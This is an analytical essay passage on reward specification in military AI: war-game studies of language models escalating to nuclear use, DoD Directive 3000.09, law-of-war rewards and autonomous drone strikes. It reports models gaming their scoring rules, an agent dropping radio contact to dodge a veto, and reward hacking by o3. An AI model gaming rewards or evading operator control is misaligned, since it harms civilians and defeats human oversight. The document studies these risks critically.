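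Wiener pointed out that Nelson took risks because he had correctly judged the fleets facing him to be inexperienced, rather than planning for a perfect opponent. An agent trained on past battles can learn to judge its opponents in a similar way, but unlike the boat in the lagoon, it faces opponents who can manipulate its targets. If they study its record and discover that it gets points for cities, they can give up a city to draw its forces away from something the score leaves out, such as a supply road.

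American commanders in Vietnam had this problem without using reinforcement learning. The war had no front line to show who was winning, so they counted enemy dead. Their strategy was attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them. Officers' careers depended partly on the counts, which gave units a reason to inflate them and to count dead civilians as enemy fighters. During Operation Speedy Express, in 1968 and 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported almost 11,000 enemy dead but captured only about 750 weapons. Even an accurate count would have been a bad measure, because the aim was a South Vietnamese government that could survive, and killing more people did not necessarily help achieve that.

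### RAND's advice to start small

*Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024) assesses for the US Department of Defense what could go wrong if reinforcement learning supported command at the operational level, where a commander coordinates many units over a whole campaign. It focuses on "broad" applications, in which a long and complicated process leads to a few decisions with large consequences.

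The RAND team found that most of the difficulties grow as the task gets broader. A broader application needs more training data and larger simulations, possibly more than the department can supply. Defining precisely what the system should be trained to do also becomes harder. The literature offers remedies for individual problems, but the team found no solution that covered all the problems a broad application is likely to have.

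People are also reluctant to rely on a system whose decisions they cannot follow, so Bunch and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to be confined to processes that humans already carry out and can therefore evaluate. This may frustrate anyone hoping for superhuman strategy, but it is a useful safeguard against a bad score. A staff officer who has planned supply convoys for years will notice a plan that is fast only because it leaves the wounded behind.

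They advise starting with narrow AI on smaller problems, which carries less risk and could help to train broader systems later. Starting small is sound, since a narrow task often has a goal that people can state and check. The claim about training broader systems needs more caution. Good scores for moving fuel, scheduling aircraft and repairing tanks do not add up to a score for a campaign, because none of them contains the reason for fighting it. A good record on small tasks would therefore be weak evidence of how a system behaves when somebody has to put that reason into its score.

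### Language models in simulated crises

Language models seem to offer a way to avoid choosing a score, because a commander can describe the aim in words. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested how such models behave as leaders in a crisis. They had eight copies of the same model lead eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. Each turn, a country could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Some simulations began peacefully, and others just after an invasion or a cyberattack.

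All five models in the study, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in some way, often suddenly and unpredictably. Most escalated even in the peaceful scenario. Countries tended to fall into arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as a starting point.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 two-sided games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from a ladder of 30 options. The action did not have to match the announcement. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the part of the ladder that begins with a limited nuclear strike. That part also includes threats against cities, so the figure may overstate how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon. No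 model ever chose any of the eight options for backing down, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender.

Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that the models' training may make escalation easier to learn than giving way, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is the scoring rule. Each option has a hidden number, and after every turn the side with the higher number gains territory in proportion to the gap. A lead of 5 wins the game outright. A side that concedes while its rival attacks therefore always loses territory.

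One detail of the rule even makes it profitable to use a nuclear weapon first. A threat to destroy cities counts as a much milder threat until somebody has crossed the line into nuclear use:

| Option | Number on the ladder | Counts as, before any nuclear use | Counts as, after nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major conventional operations | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Nuclear threat against forces | 350 | 350 | 350 |
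| Limited nuclear use | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Strategic nuclear threat against cities | 850 | 350 | 850 |

Against an opponent fighting at 80, threatening cities creates a gap of 270 before any nuclear use and 770 afterwards. Payne added the rule to preserve the distinction between threatening and acting, which is realistic in some respects. But a leader who wants a threat to count in full then needs someone to use a nuclear weapon first. The territory score also doesn't count deaths.

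The models could not see the numbers, but they saw territory change after each turn. In some games they were also told that whoever held more territory at a deadline would win everything. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was "losing on the only victory metric (territory)" before it chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Wiener's phrase, a nominal victory on points, would fairly describe the goal it was pursuing.

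The score does not fully explain how the models played, because GPT-5.2 often ignored it. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when it wrote that its position was getting worse, and it lost all four games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight and crossed the nuclear threshold in every one. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained under one time limit may not be under another. That is a good reason to vary the time limit in tests, but the deadline games also had more extreme stories. Players read in one that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

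*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) removed both the opponent and the score. Experts from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 multiple-choice questions, and asked eight models each question five times.

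In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but it also most often chose not to escalate at all, at 58%.

The 1.9% rate can't be compared directly with Payne's 20 games out of 21, because it is measured per choice rather than per game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing on each, or about 31 choices per game. If every choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, about 45% of such games would include it, so a model that seems cautious in a single answer can still be dangerous over many.

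The answers also varied when the same question was repeated, and all five runs agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. That inconsistency makes the models a poor basis for decisions about war, whatever their average answer. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike increased how often three of the models chose them.

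### Can training rewards explain the escalation?

None of these three studies trained a model on the outcome of a game. The territory score in Payne's games did not change any network's weights, so it worked like an instruction rather than a reward in reinforcement learning. If rewards are to blame, they must be the ones the developers used earlier, for other purposes.

The evidence that training on human feedback causes escalation is weak. One of the five models that Rivera and colleagues tested, GPT-4-Base, escalated without such training, so the training isn't necessary for escalation. They also cite earlier work in which war games that relied heavily on ordinary computer models were more likely to end in nuclear use. The work suggested this was because those models left out the non-material harms of war. Their goal was incomplete too, but people had written it into the software by hand.

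Payne suspects that training on human feedback had the opposite effect. Human raters tend to prefer answers that sound peaceful, so this training may have made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate unless defeat looked certain. Even at its most extreme, GPT-5.2 limited its strikes to military targets and stopped short of all-out nuclear war, though the game's random accidents twice pushed it into one. Payne concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that the training caused this reluctance, because the details of the training are secret and the models differ in other ways.

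The models' training text is at least as plausible a cause. It includes a large Cold War literature that treats small nuclear weapons as usable, and a model playing a leader in a crisis may write what a leader in those books would say. Reinforcement learning on tests may also contribute. Late snapshots of o3 had become more inclined to do whatever they believed a grader rewarded, and a model with that habit might treat a stated victory condition as what is being graded. This is a guess, because nobody has looked for the effect in a war game.

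Two experiments would help separate these causes. Researchers could change the rules while keeping the same models, for example by taking away territory for every city destroyed, to see whether the models start to make concessions. They could also run the original game with snapshots of one model taken before and after each stage of training. Outsiders can run the first experiment now because Payne has published the code, but the second needs snapshots that usually only the developers have.

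## Rules, law and testing for weapons that learn

The agents and language models in the war games acted only in simulations, but a real weapon that picks its own targets has to meet the rules of the armed forces that use it. In the United States, the main rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive doesn't mention rewards or reinforcement learning, so it can stop a weapon with a badly specified goal only if one of its general requirements exposes the fault.

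### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen, either individually or as a specific group. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not, so a drone sent to destroy any tank of that model is autonomous.

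These definitions depend on who selects the target, not on whether the software's behavior was programmed or learned. A gun that follows hand-written rules is autonomous if it picks its own targets, while a software pilot that has learned to outfly every human is semi-autonomous if it shoots only at aircraft its operator has chosen.

The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system. It would therefore not cover a learned planning aid for commanders, of the kind RAND assessed, although bad advice about a campaign could kill more people than a faulty drone. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said in 2023 that it prohibits no particular weapon and does not cover science and technology work (Breaking Defense). Engineers often first choose a reward during that early research. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds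 that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles under an operator's supervision are exempt if they attack only equipment. So are semi-autonomous weapons and some non-lethal ones. When the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the directive's section on testing. Human Rights Watch wants the Defense Department to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent.

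### Which version is in force

The directive's current text took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year thereafter. The update was due by September at the latest and was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) discussed what it should contain in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

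The memorandum gives some idea of what the update will emphasise. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, it calls for AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that respect the chain of command. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that it also places accountability for military AI within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. An annual review would suit a fast-moving technology better than the ten-year cycle that produced the 2023 version. But respect for the chain of command addresses only part of the problem, because a drone can follow every order and still do harm that nobody thought to forbid.

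### Would the requirements catch a flawed reward?

The directive is best known for requiring that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary does not define "appropriate". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version never used the phrase "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, though many people believe US policy requires one. The 2023 version doesn't use it either. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets. A flaw in the reward used to train the weapon can affect which targets it chooses, unless a test has exposed the flaw first.

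Several requirements could expose one:

| Requirement | Fault it could expose | How the fault could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tests against adversaries who adapt | A tactic that works only against the opponents in training | The test range lacks the same things as the simulator |
| Analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour | A loophole, such as losing radio contact to avoid a veto | No test creates a situation in which the loophole pays |
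| A check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets | A reward that does not count civilian harm | Reviewers cannot read the targeting logic in a neural network |
| Monitoring for changes in the system or its surroundings | A lesson that was right in training but wrong in a new place | The first sign of the change may be a wrong attack |
| Clear procedures for switching functions off | Any harmful behaviour that an operator notices in time | The enemy jams the radio, or the attack is over in seconds |

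The third requirement comes closest to addressing badly specified goals, because reviewers have to compare the design with what commanders and operators intend. For a weapon trained by reinforcement learning, they could start by reading the reward. The directive doesn't require this, but a reviewer who saw ten points for every missile site and no other term would have good reason to stop the programme.

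Developers must show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so testing can miss whatever those requirements omit. If engineers also write the reward from the requirements, the reward will have the same omission. OpenAI had this problem with its flattering update to GPT-4o, when it used the same kind of user feedback to train the model and to judge it. The directive defines a failure partly as an inability to perform "as intended or designed", which treats the two as more or less the same, but a weapon with a flawed reward can perform as designed and still not as intended.

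People who did not help write the reward are more likely to notice what is missing from it. The Pentagon's independent testing office approves operational test plans for major programmes and any others it chooses to oversee, so the test plan for a cheap drone may not need its approval.

Detecting rare faults also takes many tests. If a weapon attacks the wrong target in one mission out of 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that 500 test missions will include no such attack. It takes about 3,000 missions without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Few programmes could afford that many live flights. Simulation can provide enough missions, and the directive encourages it for retesting software, but extra runs will not correct a simulator that leaves out the structural limits of a real aircraft.

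A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its "system algorithms" differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A retrained weapon may need no new review if "algorithms" means only the training method, but every update might need one if the term includes the network's weights. The difference matters because agents in the maze experiments with coloured lines and gems ended up with different preferences even though they trained in the same way on the same reward. The testing rules are stricter, since they call for checks after later changes to make sure that critical safety features still work. They also require developers to show that they can reprogram the system quickly when it misbehaves. This is sensible, but each quick correction produces a policy that partly differs from the one the officials approved.

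### The law of war as a reward

A designer might hope to avoid these problems by putting the law of war into the reward. The law has three main principles for choosing targets. Distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects, never on civilians or soldiers who have surrendered. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

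Distinction is harder in the field than in a simulator, where every figure carries a label and the program can subtract points for hitting a civilian. A farmer with a rifle may be guarding sheep, and a fighter who has just dropped a rifle may be surrendering or reaching for a grenade. A person judges this from context, including what happened in the village the day before, and a drone's camera may record none of that context.

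For proportionality, the obvious formula is

reward = military advantage − w × civilian harm

where w is the price of harm. Choosing w is as hard as deciding what a city is worth in soldiers. Even with a good value for w, the advantage changes constantly. Destroying a bridge may be proportionate while an armoured column is crossing it and excessive a week later, when the front has moved and only villagers use it. The law also judges an attack by what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, while a reward usually depends on what happened. A reckless strike that happens to hit nobody earns full points. The luck averages out over many training runs, but only according to how often civilians appear in the simulator.

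Precaution shows most clearly what is wrong with expressing a legal duty as a number of points. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a building holds enemy fighters and a 5% chance that it holds only civilians. Hitting the fighters earns 10 points and hitting the civilians loses 100. A second look from another angle would reveal who is inside, but loses 6 points for time and fuel. Striking at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points on average. Looking first is worth 0.95 × 10 − 6 = 3.5, so the agent learns not to look. If the penalty for hitting civilians is 200 points, striking at once is worth −0.5 and the agent learns to look. But if the chance of civilians then falls to 1%, striking at once is worth 7.9 and looking first is worth 3.9, so the agent again learns not to look.

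A rule that the weapon must always check before attacking would not match the law, because the law requires only feasible precautions. A pilot under fire may lawfully skip a check that would be required in safer conditions. Designers could instead train a reward model on the judgements of military lawyers. This might work better than a formula, but it would have the same weaknesses as other learned rewards. The lawyers would be judging cases from facts already written down for them, but finding out the facts is often the hardest part of a real attack.

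The directive requires lawyers to review each weapon, and the people who authorise or operate it to follow the law of war. This works well when an operator chooses each target. With an autonomous weapon, somebody must judge before launch whether every attack it might make in the area where it is used will be lawful. That is much easier for an empty stretch of sea than for a town.

### Limits instead of prices

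The directive does not ask for weapons that never fail. In its definition, developers must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This is close to a constrained problem in mathematics, which sets a limit on harm instead of a price:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

As before, J(π) is the expected return of policy π. C(π) is the expected harm per mission, and d is the most harm that the designers will accept. Constrained reinforcement learning methods try to maximize J(π) while keeping C(π) at or below d.

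An invented choice between two policies shows how a limit differs from a penalty:

| Policy | Points per mission | Expected civilian deaths per mission | Score with a penalty of 100 per death | Score with a penalty of 200 per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 0.02 | 58 | 56 |
| Bold | 100 | 0.30 | 70 | 40 |

A penalty of 200 is enough to make the careful policy score higher. If the mission later becomes more important and its points double, the bold policy scores higher again, by 140 to 116, because the extra points outweigh the penalty for deaths. Under a limit of 0.1 deaths per mission, the bold policy can't be used on every mission, however many points it earns.

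A common way to train under such a limit is to penalize harm and keep adjusting the penalty. The designers choose how much harm they will accept, and the algorithm raises the penalty when average harm is above that limit and lowers it when harm is below. Here the penalty would settle near 143 points per death, where the two policies score the same.

They may still be surprised that the highest-scoring policy within the limit flies boldly in two missions out of seven and carefully in the rest. This policy scores about 71 points and uses the whole allowance of 0.1 deaths, because leaving any of it unused would lower the score. A commander would rightly be dismissed for taking extra risks because nobody had died earlier in the week.

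An average also conceals how the harm is distributed. A limit of 0.1 expected deaths per mission permits ten deaths in one mission out of a hundred:

| Pattern of harm | Expected deaths per mission | Chance that a mission kills anyone | Average deaths in the worst 1% of missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death in every 10 missions | 0.1 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 deaths in 1 mission out of 100 | 0.1 | 1% | 10 |
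| 100 deaths in 1 mission out of 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 10 |

Limiting the chance that a mission kills anyone would make this worse, because it favours the pattern with the rarest and largest disaster. Limiting the average number of deaths in the worst 1% of missions rules out both of the more extreme patterns if designers set the limit below 10, but it does not distinguish between them. Designers can combine several limits, but none of them expresses proportionality, because the law applies to each attack separately and a good average does not excuse an unlawful attack.

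The limit also covers only the harm that C counts. If C counts deaths, destroying a town's water supply doesn't count toward the limit until people die from it, which may be after the simulated mission ends. Training satisfies the limit only approximately, and only in the simulator.

Separate software can block a few kinds of dangerous action, as the altitude filter on the X-62A does. For example, a program can block fire at coordinates on a list of hospitals and schools. But the list must be accurate, and such a program can't protect a person who is trying to surrender.

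### The arguments for waiting and for going ahead

In a 2018 paper written mainly for the defence community, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made an early argument for keeping reinforcement learning out of weapons. It cited the circling boat and an agent that killed its own character in a Road Runner game because it could score more by staying on the first level. EFF concluded from such cases, and from the poor behaviour of trained agents in unfamiliar conditions, that armed forces should not deploy these systems without significant breakthroughs in reliability. It recommended using machine learning for logistics, maintenance and defensive cybersecurity instead.

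Parts of the paper are out of date. EFF wrote that AI lacked the most basic common sense, but this is no longer true of the best language models, and machine-learned pilots have since flown real fighter aircraft safely under supervision. The paper's main condition still applies, because nobody has found a general way to prevent reward hacking, and models released in 2026 still exploit their rewards. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar position on a wider class of weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that it wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons outright.

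Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that human operators can be too slow. A missile that appears 18 kilometres away and flies at 900 metres per second arrives in 20 seconds. An operator who needs five seconds for each decision can approve only four shots in that time, so at least six of ten missiles arriving together would get through. The directive reflects this argument by exempting supervised defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from senior review.

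Officials also want to buy weapons faster. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force as saying it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders had already come to see the directive's senior review as a bureaucratic barrier. Buying weapons quickly is easy to confuse with using weapons that react quickly. The need to react within seconds is a reason to automate a decision, but not to shorten the tests, and a weapon that nobody can stop in time needs more of them.

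Jamming is another strong argument for autonomy, since a drone that has lost its radio link can't receive an operator's permission. Rivals' programmes add to the pressure, since a country that delays building autonomous weapons may face rivals that already have them. The United States is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that by 2 December officials had received a memo with deadlines for organising it.

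These arguments support autonomy, but only partly support reinforcement learning. Hand-written software can shoot down a missile just as quickly, and automated defences have existed for decades. Learning is most useful where nobody can write good rules, as in a dogfight, but those are also the tasks where a complete reward is hardest to write. As for rivals, EFF argued that if either America or Russia fielded weapons that react in unforeseen ways, it would be against the other's interests. It therefore wanted militaries to share their safety research even while they compete. That advice is harder to follow during a war, but the reasoning still holds, because a rival's faulty drone can start a battle that neither government wanted.

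### What the drones in Ukraine learned

Autonomous drones have already killed people in Ukraine, but there is no public evidence that reinforcement learning was involved. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes two cases. In 2024, ten Ukrainian drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. Their maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI had identified the targets. In July 2026, a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

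Both accounts suggest that the drones used image recognition. Such software usually learns what a soldier or a fuel tank looks like from labelled pictures, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the models learn the appearance of a category without ever seeing the actual target. The drones may also have used other kinds of learning, for example in steering, but nobody has documented it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also warns that machine-learning weapons can exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee. The research cited for this concerned simulated hide-and-seek players trained by reinforcement learning, whereas a program that only recognises fuel tanks has no score to raise by finding a loophole.

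In both cases, people had still set incomplete goals. An instruction to hit whatever is in a field covers farmers as well as soldiers, and an instruction to hit propane tanks makes no exception for tanks with people sheltering nearby. A weapon with perfect image recognition would have carried out either instruction.

The deadliest reported case of 2026 also does not fit the pattern of reward hacking. During the war on Iran, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, none of which is a learned reward. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released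 its findings by 26 November.

The directive's senior review would probably not have applied at Minab. If people chose each target with the software's help, the weapons were at most semi-autonomous. Under the rules, the main safeguard is the human decision, but 1,000 targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people will have worked in parallel, but at that pace a human decision can become a formality.

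### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules, and the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the final text left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

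JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from the United States and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so either country alone could have blocked a stronger text. According to campaigners, most countries supported work towards a treaty. Those countries could negotiate one elsewhere, but it would not bind states that refused to join, including leading developers of these weapons.

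Even a binding treaty might not cover a flawed reward. Castellanos-Jankiewicz examined the draft government experts had prepared for the conference and found that it deals with human control before and during an attack. Once an enemy jams a drone, the only human control left is the choices people made before launch. For a learned weapon, the reward is one of the most important of those choices. The manufacturer's engineers may have written it years earlier, and the draft assigns no responsibility to manufacturers.
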